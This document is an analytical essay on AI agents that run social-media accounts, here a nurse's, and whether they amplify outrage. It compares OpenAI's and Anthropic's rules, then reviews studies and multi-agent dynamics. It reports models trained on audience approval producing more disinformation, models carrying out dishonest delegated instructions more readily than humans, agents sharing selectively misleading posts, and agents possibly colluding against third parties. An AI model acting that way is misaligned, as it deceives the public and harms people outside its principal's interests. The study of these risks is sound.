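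Two older rules, both in the 2025 version, limit what an agent may do on its own initiative. The first forbids the model from acting as an enforcer of law or morality, so an agent could not secretly suppress Item B to improve relations in the town, or decide on its own to spread Item A to expose the hospital's managers. The second requires a shared understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, when it must pause for approval and when its authority expires. The instruction "Keep my account active" specifies none of these. But OpenAI also warned against asking for approval of trivial things, because people who have to confirm everything stop reading what they confirm.

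All of this is what OpenAI is aiming for. The company admits that its models don't yet fully follow it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. It says Claude's principals are Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and users. Everyone else is a non-principal, including the nurse's followers and the hostel residents. Claude should be honest and considerate towards non-principals without representing their interests, much as a decent negotiator treats the other side.

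Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its place, and then to adjust for the ways it differs from a human. Such a professional stays within the scope of the job, points out mistakes while respecting the client's final decision, and doesn't harm or deceive third parties on the client's behalf. Anthropic thus in effect rejects Brougham's view that an advocate must protect the client whatever the harm to others.

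Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, looking for the goal behind it and the unstated standards the user would expect. It should respect the user's right to make decisions about her own life, and care about her long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. Anthropic warns against technology that serves people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, which is a reason not to learn from the nurse's late-night clicks.

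When an action might do harm, Claude should weigh how likely, severe, widespread and reversible the harm is. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without instructions than for what a principal asked for. It also treats direct harms as worse than harms that happen through other people's free choices. An explicit order therefore makes sharing Item B easier to justify, and any hostility would be an indirect harm because it would come from readers' reactions. But a standing instruction isn't specific to Item B, so the agent's choice of that report is at least partly uninstructed.

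Anthropic goes further than OpenAI in asking its model to consider its effect on public reasoning. It wants Claude to help people think well by their own standards and to play a good part in how a society forms its beliefs. On contested political questions, Claude should by default behave somewhat like a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people on all sides. But Anthropic says this doesn't justify false balance or cowardice about uncomfortable truths. Avoiding Item A only because it is unpleasant would misapply the constitution.

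Under its unusually strict honesty rule, Claude should basically never deceive anyone it interacts with, including by deliberately creating a false impression through true statements or selective framing. The 20 accurate crime reports that made hostel residents look 33 times as violent as their neighbours would create such an impression. But the rule applies only to Claude's own sincere assertions, not to persuasive writing a user has asked for.

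Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as focused on rules of action and the constitution as focused on character. The nurse can often work out from the Model Spec which instruction will take priority. Under the constitution, she depends more on Claude's judgment, which may handle an unforeseen case better but is harder for her to predict.

### Where both documents leave the answer open

These principles give roughly the following results for the two reports. These results are inferences from general rules, and a particular model might act differently.

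| Situation | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She orders a repost of Item A | Repost, after a warning if it could hurt her | The same |
| She orders a repost of Item B | Repost, since an accurate court report is not hateful in itself | Probably repost, perhaps after suggesting context |
| Standing instruction, Item A | Ask her | Ask her |
| Standing instruction, Item B | Ask or leave it alone | Ask or leave it alone, with more weight on the effect on readers |
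| She orders a repost of every hostel crime and nothing else | Unclear | Unclear, with a stronger push for context |

The two companies agree about single reposts, but their guidance is less helpful for the last row, where the agent knows that the series will mislead. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its model not to mislead third parties, even by leaving things out, but let an explicit instruction override this default. It also told the model to present one side of an argument if a user asks. Both rules favour the nurse, but OpenAI also promised not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or manipulation, and it is hard to say whether one account with 4,000 followers could ever fall under that promise.

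Anthropic's constitution is difficult to apply here because a repost could count as the agent's statement or the nurse's. If it is the agent's, selective sharing comes close to deception. If the nurse is speaking through the agent, the agent is more like someone who helps write a one-sided speech. That comparison is less convincing when the agent acts on a standing instruction, because the nurse didn't choose which posts to share and may not know that the agent is being selective.

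Neither company specifies how much harm to bystanders should outweigh a benefit to the user. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The angry email is an easier case than Item B in one important respect, because the sender is the one who may regret it. The nurse might repost Item B, gain 50 followers and never regret it, while the hostel residents are harmed.

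The agent can best resolve most of these doubts by asking her, but she may be on a twelve-hour shift. OpenAI advised in 2025 that when an agent can't tell what its user wants, it should err on the side of caution and limit harm that can't be undone. Deleting a repost doesn't make people forget they saw it, so caution means leaving both items alone until she answers. But if the only source for Item A is a patient's daughter, and her post will be hard to find by morning, waiting may amount to a decision not to help the daughter.

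## Do agents spread more outrage than their users would?

OpenAI and Anthropic both want an agent to be cautious about taking up contentious subjects in the nurse's name, but agents don't always behave as their developers intend. People share plenty of enraging posts on their own, so an agent adds to the outrage only if it spreads more of them than its user would have.

Agents might spread more outrage than their users would. An agent that learns from likes and replies may learn that angry posts get more of them. The language model inside it may have biases of its own, such as keeping the alarming part of a story and dropping the rest. And people may let an agent do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. The evidence comes mostly from simulations, laboratory games and networks where AI agents talk to one another, and some of it suggests that agents are calmer than people.

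### Training on audience reactions

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to a language model when its training rewards it for winning over an audience. They had models write sales pitches, election campaign statements and social media posts. For the posts, a model read a news article and wrote competing posts about it. Twenty simulated users compared two posts at a time, wrote down their thoughts and chose the one they preferred. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all twenty, each with a different biography.

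El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the post that most of the simulated users preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the losing post. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what the simulated users thought of both posts, which gives it information about why one won. They applied both methods to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o then checked the results for disinformation, such as invented details, and other problems.

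| Model | How often the audience preferred its posts to the untrained model's | Posts with disinformation | Campaign statements with populist rhetoric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | 26.69% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% (+139%) | 30.01% (+12%) |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% (+189%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | 23.02% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% (−15%) | 24.45% (+6%) |
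| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% (−29%) | 24.97% (+8%) |

The brackets show the relative change from the untrained model. El and Zou's headline result, a 7.5% boost in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation, comes from Qwen trained with text feedback. Its posts won 57.5% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Disinformation rose from about 17 posts in a thousand to 48. This is a real deterioration, especially since El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but GPT-4o still found no disinformation in 95% of the posts. The same training made disinformation less common in Llama's posts.

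El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, education, income and similar traits instead of by biographies. Populist rhetoric rose again in both models under both methods. Disinformation in the posts rose only for Qwen with text feedback, from 2.70% to 4.79%. The untrained Qwen model's disinformation rate was 1.66% in the first experiment and 2.70% in this one, so a difference of one percentage point may be mostly noise.

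El and Zou didn't measure whether training on engagement makes an agent share more divisive but true content. One of their examples of disinformation is a post that put the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan at 80, when the article had reported at least 78. Reposting Item B doesn't involve making anything up. The populist rhetoric is more relevant, since it often sets one group against another. In one example, an untrained model praised a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions had the candidate oppose the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. But such rhetoric became only 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points more common in the main experiment.

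The nurse's agent also learns differently, probably by keeping notes on which posts did well rather than by changing the underlying model, although a vendor could train a model on all its customers' results. El and Zou tested real people's reactions only to sales pitches, and they chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. Still, the experiment gives some reason to worry about which posts agents select. A fact-checker could catch an invented death toll but would find no error if an agent had learned to choose Item B over the photo of the ward's garden.

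### What models keep when they retell a story

If the agent summarises Item A or adds a comment, it has to decide what to leave out. Psychologists study such choices with transmission chains, in which each person retells the previous person's version of a story. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield ran chains with ChatGPT in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023). Like people in earlier experiments, the model tended to preserve negative, threatening and social information, and details that fitted gender stereotypes. An agent with these biases might keep the assault and the hostel from Item B and drop the background. But the nurse might do the same, so the biases don't make the agent worse than its user.

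A newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, toned emotions down. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 calls to the model, each with the instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They wrote five versions of a post about changing jobs, ranging from flat to frantic. On a seven-point scale of emotional intensity, the most frantic version fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on average, and the next most intense from 5.05 to 1.50.

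Anger persisted, however. In another set of posts, each version expressed one main emotion. After 100 retellings, 94% of the angry posts still came across as mainly angry. Only 4% of the disgusted posts still came across as disgusted, and most had become hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara then told the model to share the final text with a human reader. That step reduced the proportion of angry texts from 94% to 59%, and most of the others became hopeful.

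This last step is closest to what the nurse's agent does, because it involves writing for people. It suggests that the agent might soften an angry story without anyone asking it to. But Ghafouri and Ferrara tested emotion only on posts about changing jobs, and a bitter resignation is easier to present as a fresh start than a hospital's concealment of avoidable deaths. The agent also can't soften a post that it shares without adding or changing any text.

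A calmer version can be more misleading. Ghafouri and Ferrara also ran chains with a short article about a city renovating its libraries. On average, about nine of the 26 details they tracked survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 retellings. Names, places and sums of money tended to last, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt quickly disappeared. If Item B lost the same kinds of detail, readers would still learn about the man, the town and the conviction, but not that hostel residents commit assault no more often than their neighbours. In follow-up surveys, people found the retold texts more credible but remembered fewer facts. An agent that retells a story only once would lose less, unless other models had already summarised it.

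*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) finds that open-ended instructions pull texts towards a model's defaults more strongly than narrow ones. An agent told to "keep my account active" is therefore more likely to fall back on those defaults than one told to "summarise this report in two sentences".

### What agents do on their own social networks

On Chirper.ai, a social network that opened in 2023, people write a short description of a character, and an AI agent posts, comments and follows others as that character. For *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (2026), Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara collected posts and comments by about 75,000 of these agents. They used a classifier to score each text's toxicity, roughly how abusive or hateful it was, and counted the highest-scoring tenth as toxic.

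Agents were more likely to reply toxically to toxic posts than to harmless ones. Of the agents that replied toxically to both kinds, about 68% had no instruction to be toxic. Coppolillo and colleagues also used the number of toxic posts an agent had commented on to predict whether it had ever replied toxically. The predictions were right about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "yes".

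The researchers conclude that exposure to toxicity shapes how agents behave. This is plausible, but differences in how much agents comment could explain much of the link between exposure and toxic replies. An agent that comments a thousand times has more chances to encounter toxic posts and to write something toxic than one that comments ten times. Agents that had answered more harmless posts were also more likely to have written a toxic reply, though the likelihood rose more slowly than it did with toxic posts.

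The audit also can't show how toxic agents are overall, because its main definition counts a tenth of the texts as toxic whatever they contain. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) used a fixed threshold and found that more than 97% of early Chirper content was not toxic. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that most of the toxic content came from many moderately toxic agents, much as it does among people. Most of these agents ran on models that are now old. GPT-3.5 wrote about a third of the texts that Coppolillo and colleagues studied, and GPT-4 wrote 0.3%.

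On Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, OpenClaw agents post, comment and vote while their owners can only watch. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of these agents for the first month and looked at how they changed after their most upvoted post. Of the 9,214 agents with a detailed enough description and posting history, 71% then wrote posts less similar to their description. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, where 1 would be a perfect match.

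If upvotes caused this, a burst of likes for Item A could lead the nurse's agent away from nursing. But Feng and colleagues measured whether agents changed subject, not whether they became angrier. Upvotes also may not have caused the change, since agents drifted from their descriptions over time in general. In addition, 57% of the posts in the data were commands for trading a digital token, more than half of them from a single day. An agent that started posting these commands after its most popular post would look as if upvotes had changed it.

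The evidence that upvotes make agents post more is also weak. The most popular agents wrote about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Less popular agents wrote only about 35% of their posts after their most upvoted one.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg built a social network in which language models played American voters who posted, reposted and followed each other. The network had no elaborate ranking like a real platform's, but it still split into partisan camps, a few accounts got most of the attention, and more extreme voices gained an advantage. The researchers tried six remedies, including a chronological feed, but these helped only modestly and sometimes made another problem worse.

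This suggests that agents could amplify partisan content even if nobody trained them for engagement. However, the researchers had given the agents partisan identities to act out. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) attributes polarization in such simulations partly to how researchers describe the characters. When a voter is described mainly as a Republican or a Democrat, the model may portray someone more crudely partisan than the real person.

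### Do people let agents do what they would not do themselves?

The agent's instructions matter as well as its habits. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, participants saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

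Other participants had a machine report for them. About three quarters of those who wrote explicit rules, such as reporting a three as a three, remained honest. Others just set a goal somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, which let them profit from a lie without having to spell it out. Only 12% to 16% of this group chose full honesty.

Participants also wrote instructions in ordinary language for either human agents or language models. They didn't consistently ask the models to cheat more, but the models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicitly forbidding cheating in the task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

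"Help it grow" is a similarly vague goal. If the nurse suspects that angry posts attract followers, she can benefit from them without asking for one. An agent might publish them without raising the objections a human assistant might.

But the comparison is loose. The participants knew what an honest report would be and chose whether to cheat for money. The nurse may have no idea that a goal of growth could lead her agent to share stories about hostels, and sharing an accurate report isn't cheating. Her name is also on the account, which gives her a reason to be careful. The experiments show that vague goals can make people less honest, but not that they make people less restrained about sharing divisive truths. Researchers could test this by having people choose between goals such as "inform my followers" and "maximise replies".

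### Are agents milder than people?

Developers train most widely used models to avoid abuse, so an agent may well be more polite than its user. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025), researchers simulating hostile online discussions had to instruct safety-trained models to answer toxic messages with toxic ones. This result seems to conflict with the Chirper audit, perhaps because many Chirper agents ran on older models with weaker safeguards.

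Evidence from Moltbook supports the view that agents spread less outrage than people do. Feng and colleagues used a language model to label emotions in Moltbook and Reddit posts and comments. Agents on Moltbook expressed more joy and trust, while people on Reddit expressed more anger, especially in comments. Most hostile comments on Moltbook got no reply, and most replies to the rest were neutral.

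Hostility still spread within threads. When the original post was hostile, 13.7% of the comments were too, compared with 3.6% under other posts. The subject may explain some of this, since a contentious topic can make both the post and its comments hostile. Differences in subject could also explain some of the gap between Moltbook and Reddit, because agents trading tokens have less to argue about than people discussing an election.

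Safety training may even make agents noticeably unlike people. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) found that software could tell AI replies from human ones at least 85% of the time. The models that imitated people best had not been trained to follow instructions.

This evidence is about what agents write, and a polite agent can still spread divisive content. It might repost Item B with the comment "Worth reading", which no toxicity filter would flag. Training a model not to insult people does little to make it account for what readers will believe after seeing a series of accurate crime reports. The evidence that agents write mildly is therefore more reassuring about angry comments than about which posts they share.

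### Comparing agents with their own users

Nobody seems to have shown a user and the user's own agent the same feed and compared what each shares. The closest studies compare what people and models write.

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,186 X users who had replied to political posts around the 2024 American election. Six language models replied to the same posts on these users' behalf. In one version, the model received only the user's political leaning: Democratic, Republican or neither. In the other, it received the user's nickname, profile and a sample of earlier posts.

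Given only a user's political leaning, the models tended to write milder replies than the real users did and often got their politics wrong. Given the user's earlier posts as well, they matched people's politics better but exaggerated them. DeepSeek's replies for Republican users took the Republican side 95% of the time, up from 45%. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The extra context also made the replies more toxic, and the models overused partisan hashtags, emojis and emotional phrases. They caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

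This is the best evidence that an agent might spread more outrage than its user, and it raises a problem with having the agent learn the nurse's wishes from her old posts. If she has complained about hospital managers a few times, the agent might post about little else on her account. But the models were imitating people in political arguments and did not have the option of staying silent. An agent told to protect the nurse's reputation might do better with the same information.

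In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 10,659 agents in real use on Moltbook with their owners' X accounts. They compared 43 features of the posts, including angry words, moral language and political leaning. On many of these features, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that scored higher too. This was true even of agents with no public description, which suggests that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use. This may also create a privacy risk, since 34.6% of the agents revealed sensitive personal information about their owners.

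An agent's use of angry words can correlate with its owner's even if the agent is much angrier or much calmer. For example, the correlation would be perfect if every agent used exactly half as many angry words as its owner. Luo and colleagues also left out the owners' retweets and replies, so their data can't show whether agents share the same posts their owners would.

An agent whose posts are milder than its user's could still spread more outrage in total, because it can post much more often, including when the user is tired or at work. Suppose the nurse shares two posts a day and 15% of them express outrage, which makes about two such posts a week. If her agent shares 20 posts a day and only 5% of them express outrage, her followers will get seven a week.

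## What changes when millions of agents make the same choice?

If the nurse's agent publishes seven angry posts a week where she would have published two, people in her town will hardly notice. A million people using agents like hers would add five million such posts a week, many of them in the same people's feeds. Some effects grow with the number of agents, while others appear only when many agents compete with one another or run on the same model.

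### Who gains and who pays for one share

Economists call a harm or benefit an externality if it falls on people who took no part in the decision. A share can produce both. Suppose it gives the nurse a benefit *b*, such as new followers, and reaches *m* viewers. Each viewer gets information worth *v*, but the resulting hostility does harm *c* per viewer. With Item B, most of that harm would fall on the hostel residents, whom viewers would trust less.

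nurse's gain = *b*

society's gain = *b* + *m* × (*v* − *c*)

An agent that serves only the nurse will share whenever *b* is positive, but society gains only if the second sum is positive. The values below are invented, with *b* = 1, *m* = 300 and *c* = 0.02.

| Worth of the information to each viewer | Nurse | Everyone else | Society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *v* = 0.01 | +1 | 300 × (0.01 − 0.02) = −3 | −2 |
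| *v* = 0.03 | +1 | 300 × (0.03 − 0.02) = +3 | +4 |

The nurse gains the same amount either way, so an agent that learns from her follower count can't tell the two cases apart. Whether sharing does more good than harm depends on what the truth is worth to the people who see it. With these numbers, the share breaks even at a *v* of about 0.017. Item A could be worth far more than that to people who use the hospital. The eighth report of a hostel conviction in a year could have negative value if it leaves readers with a false idea of the crime rate.

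The formula also shows when an agent is too timid. If Item A is about the nurse's own employer, sharing it might leave her worse off by 1, so a loyal agent would not share it, even though society would still have gained 2 with *v* at 0.03.

Nobody has measured *v* and *c* on a common scale. The feed experiments suggest that one hostile post changes a follower's feelings very little, but there is no agreed way to weigh a small loss of warmth against knowing about avoidable deaths. The formula helps identify what matters, but an agent couldn't use it to calculate the answer.

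The values also change as more accounts share the same story. Someone who has already read Item A learns nothing from seeing it again, though it may still make them angry. If a fraction *p* of the viewers have seen it before, the second row of the table becomes

society's gain = 1 + 300 × (0.03 × (1 − *p*) − 0.02) = 4 − 9*p*

This is positive only until about 44% of viewers have seen the story. The first few hundred agents to share Item A might therefore do good and the next hundred thousand do harm, although they all follow the same rule and the report is just as true. If people get less angry with each repetition, the turning point comes later. An agent can't easily tell how many followers have already seen a story, but a platform could estimate it.

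### Competition for attention

The nurse's benefit also depends on other accounts, because her followers have limited time. Attention seems to be scarce even among agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed eight months of activity by about 185,000 agents on Moltbook, the social network for agents. A few posts drew very long discussions, most went quiet within hours, and a ten-hour-old post got new comments about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of Moltbook posts received about 97% of the upvotes.

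If reach is relative, an account can gain it only if another loses it. Suppose the nurse and a local pharmacist have the same followers, and both have agents that could amplify enraging posts of little value to anyone. If only one agent does this, its account takes 1 unit of reach from the other. If both do, neither gains reach. Each account that amplifies also makes the town more hostile, which is as bad for the nurse and the pharmacist as losing 0.5 units of reach each.

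| | Pharmacist's agent holds back | Pharmacist's agent amplifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Nurse's agent holds back** | Nurse 0, pharmacist 0 | Nurse −1.5, pharmacist +0.5 |
| **Nurse's agent amplifies** | Nurse +0.5, pharmacist −1.5 | Nurse −1, pharmacist −1 |

The nurse is 0.5 better off if her agent amplifies, whatever the pharmacist's agent does. The same is true for the pharmacist, so two loyal agents will both amplify and leave each user at −1, when each would have had 0 if neither agent had amplified. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, which arises here only because the posts do more harm than good. If each amplifying account made both the nurse and the pharmacist 0.5 better off instead, both would end up at +1, and their competition would spread useful news.

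Making agents more loyal doesn't solve the problem. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents can each serve their own users well and still produce a disastrous result together. They describe a test called GovSim, in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may cooperate better, but the incentive to take more than one's share hasn't changed.

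The nurse can't do much about this alone. If her agent leaves out Item B, the ranking algorithm shows her followers something else in its place. Suppose that four times in five it is a similar post. In the example with *v* = 0.01, her restraint then spares other people a loss of 0.6 instead of 3, while she still gives up her whole benefit of 1. She may have other good reasons to hold back, such as not wanting her name on the post, but doing so probably won't make the town noticeably calmer.

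### Do people want what they use?

A company selling growth agents could argue that customers must like the result because they keep paying. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of reasoning on social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks in three situations, and told them that their answers could determine real payments. In the first situation, everyone else stayed. In the second, the researchers would also pay the other participating students at their university to leave. In the third, the student chose whether all the participating students, including themselves, would leave.

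| Active users | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average payment they wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they wanted if others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who preferred that everyone leave | 60% | 46% |

Many students were thus using something they would have paid to see gone from their campus. When the researchers asked why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out. The wording of the questions probably didn't produce the result, because students who answered the same questions about map apps wanted to keep those apps.

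The figures cover only the students who agreed to take part, 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users. Those who refused may like the platforms more, although 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The mass departure never took place, because it required two thirds of the students at a university to sign up. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at 45% on average, so they considered it a real possibility.

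The study is about using a platform rather than posting angry content on it, and students feared exclusion more than a loss of reach. But it shows that heavy use of a product is poor evidence that people are glad it exists. People could likewise buy agents that amplify outrage because their competitors have them, while wishing that nobody had them.

The second row of the table shows that students still valued TikTok at $39 when many others were due to leave, so each would have been tempted to stay. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that only helping people coordinate might not be enough to end such a trap.

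### Changing the payoffs

A common limit would restrain everyone's agents at once, so no user would be at a disadvantage. The simplest version caps the number of posts an agent may share each day. Suppose an agent that learns from replies shares 20 posts a day, one of them outraged, and the platform imposes a cap of two. The agent would probably keep the outraged post and drop milder ones, such as garden photos. Its followers would see just as much outrage and less of everything else. To avoid this, the platform would have to cap contentious posts specifically, and it would need a detector that would sometimes make errors.

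In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose that platforms be required to admit agents certified to meet standards such as user authorisation, rate limits and audits, but be allowed to block the rest. In their economic model, an unrestricted right for users to delegate imposes costs on other people, while an unrestricted right for platforms to refuse agents discourages useful ones. Their simulations illustrate the theory but don't estimate any real platform's costs. The standards also mostly concern security, privacy and system load, so a certified agent could still share posts about hostel crimes all day within its rate limit.

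Another remedy is to charge for reach. In the example with *v* = 0.01, a charge of 3 per share would make the nurse's agent account for the harm and stop sharing the post. With *v* = 0.03, the right price is −3, meaning that someone should pay her to share. A platform that can't tell the two cases apart might charge 3 for both, which would also stop the useful post, and society would lose 4. A price also favours campaigners with money. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and his co-authors discuss taxes or fees on social media, but think their evidence most strongly supports restricting design features that make people worse off for staying away. A 2023 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed charging AI companies for the harm they cause others. This seems fairer than charging a nurse who never chose the post, although a company would also struggle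 to tell which posts do harm.

Agents could also make agreements with one another. The nurse's agent might promise to leave hostel stories alone as long as the pharmacist's does. Hammond and colleagues explain that such a promise works only if it is credible, meaning that the agent can't break it or would lose a lot by doing so. Agents could in principle make credible promises by letting others inspect their software, but most of the results are theoretical. An agreement among a million accounts would also do little good if a few large ones stayed out. The same ability to make agreements could let agents agree not to mention the hospital, which would benefit its managers. Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" for secret cooperation that harms others, and an outsider might find it hard to distinguish from restraint.

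Changing the ranking looks most promising in theory. If enraging posts won no extra reach, the nurse's agent would have no reason to prefer them, and she would lose nothing by holding back. The platform could do this for every account at once, without asking any agent to cooperate. But the platform earns money from the time people spend on it, so it may not want to make the change, which would also give it even more control over what people see.

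### One model behind many accounts

People also compete for attention, so much of this applies to them too. Agents differ because many of them run on the same models. Hammond and colleagues expect this to continue, since only a few companies can afford to train the best models. They warn that agents built on the same models may share biases and fail together.

Suppose a million accounts use agents that wrongly share 5% of misleading posts. If the agents made their mistakes independently, almost every misleading post would reach the followers of about 50,000 accounts. If they all made the same mistakes, no account would share 95% of these posts, but all million would share the rest at once. The average number of shares per post is the same, but a town could probably cope better with the first pattern. A model update could also change overnight what all these accounts post, without any owner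 changing an instruction. Hammond and colleagues suggest using a variety of models, introducing updates gradually and watching for agents that behave alike.

Similarity between agents could also help. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing a copy of itself should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because the copy will probably make the same choice. The only realistic outcomes in the table are then that both agents amplify or both hold back, and holding back is better. Philosophers dispute this reasoning, since the nurse's agent doesn't cause the pharmacist's agent to do anything. The developer doesn't need the argument, because its training does affect both agents. If it supplies the agents for a million accounts, it chooses whether all of them amplify, and in the example with *v* = 0.01, amplifying could leave society 2 million worse off. But customers who want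 growth can move to another developer, so the developers also face a prisoner's dilemma.

Agents also react to one another's posts. Suppose each share leads other agents to share the post *R* more times on average. If *R* is below 1, one share eventually produces 1 ÷ (1 − *R*) shares in total, including the original, which is 2 when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the post can keep spreading until no agents are left to share it. An update that made agents slightly more responsive could therefore greatly increase how far posts spread.

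Something similar happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when it lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms didn't cause the crash but made it worse. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast. A platform could similarly pause automated sharing of a post that agents are spreading unusually quickly, while still letting people share it by hand.

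Moltbook gives mixed evidence on how likely such cascades are. On 9 February 2026, token-trading commands made up 96% of the day's posts, according to Feng and colleagues, and agents in many communities complained about them. But agents seldom argue at length. De Marzo and colleagues found that even in discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically three comments deep. Real platforms may work differently, because their ranking can show a post to people and agents who weren't looking for it.

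### What a thousand shares no longer mean

If 800 of Item B's thousand reposts came from agents with instructions like the nurse's, only 200 people chose to repost it. A councillor who sees the total could reasonably conclude that a thousand people thought it worth passing on. The accounts are real and their owners authorised the agents, but the count is still misleading because it measures how a few models respond to an instruction to grow the account. Journalists may report that the town is furious, and other agents may take the reposts as a sign that the story is popular.

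Moltbook is an extreme case of activity from which we can learn little about people. De Marzo and colleagues cite a security firm's finding that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The agents' reactions are also hard to interpret. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments tends to get about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook only about six times as many. A long discussion among agents is therefore weaker evidence that they approve of a post, and a ranking system designed around human behaviour could give it too much weight.

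The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argued that AI had made disinformation easier to create, but not easier to get into people's feeds. That is less reassuring when agents run real accounts, because the nurse, for example, already has 4,000 followers who trust her. A campaigner who learns what the nurse's agent tends to share could reach those followers by writing posts it is likely to share. If the same model runs a million accounts, one well-designed post could be shared by all of them without containing anything false.

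### When one company's caution becomes everyone's

A developer might respond by training its model not to share divisive stories, but the effect of that rule would also add up across agents, this time suppressing stories instead of spreading them. If 4% of a million agents would have shared Item A and the rule reduces this to 1%, 30,000 fewer accounts share it. Each user sees at most that her agent skipped one story. The hospital's managers benefit from a rule that no public body has approved.

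A slight political lean would be even harder to notice. Suppose the agents share 5% of the stories that embarrass one party and 4% of equally important stories that embarrass the other. An agent that considered 20 of each would share, on average, one story that embarrasses the first party and 0.8 that embarrass the second, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. Across a million accounts, a typical story that embarrasses the first party would appear on 50,000, and one that embarrasses the second on 40,000. The company might not know about the lean either.

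An agent's choices appear under the names of a million different people, so the influence of the company behind the agent looks like public opinion. Newspapers also influence public debate without a mandate, and few people think they should stop choosing stories, but readers know which newspaper they are reading and can allow for its slant or buy another one.

The company can't avoid this by having no rule, because the model's existing habits would still affect every account. It could spread the power by letting each user decide. But users who compete for attention have a reason to choose audience growth, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. A common limit ends the competition only if someone has the power to impose it on everybody.

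That power is less dangerous if it covers only the speed of automated sharing, not the subject. Pausing any post that agents are spreading unusually fast for a few hours would delay both the hospital story and the hostel story, but people could still share either one themselves immediately. A rule that agents must avoid stories about asylum, or about hospitals, would require someone to decide which true stories the town doesn't need to hear.

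## What do platforms and the law require?

X limits automated activity by type of action and by volume, but it has few rules about which true stories an agent may share. The law mostly doesn't settle this either, although account holders can still get into legal trouble for sharing accurate content.

### X's rules for automated accounts

X's *Automation rules* (2026), updated in April, require an app's developer to tell the nurse what types of automated act the app will perform, get her express consent and stop as soon as she asks. Connecting the app to her account is not enough to authorise those acts. If the developer substantially changes what the app does, it must ask her again. But she consents to types of act rather than subjects, so "reposts news stories" would probably cover both the hospital report and the hostel report. X also tells developers to ask the user's permission if they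 aren't sure about an action, which supports checking with her about Item B.

X lets an agent repost or quote for informational, entertainment or novelty purposes, but not in bulk, and doesn't let it like posts at all. An agent also can't post about trending topics, so it might not be allowed to post about the hospital on the day everyone is discussing it, but could do so a week later. An AI bot that replies to people needs X's prior written approval. X also prohibits apps that claim to get users more followers, so a vendor could break the rules just by promising what the nurse asked for.

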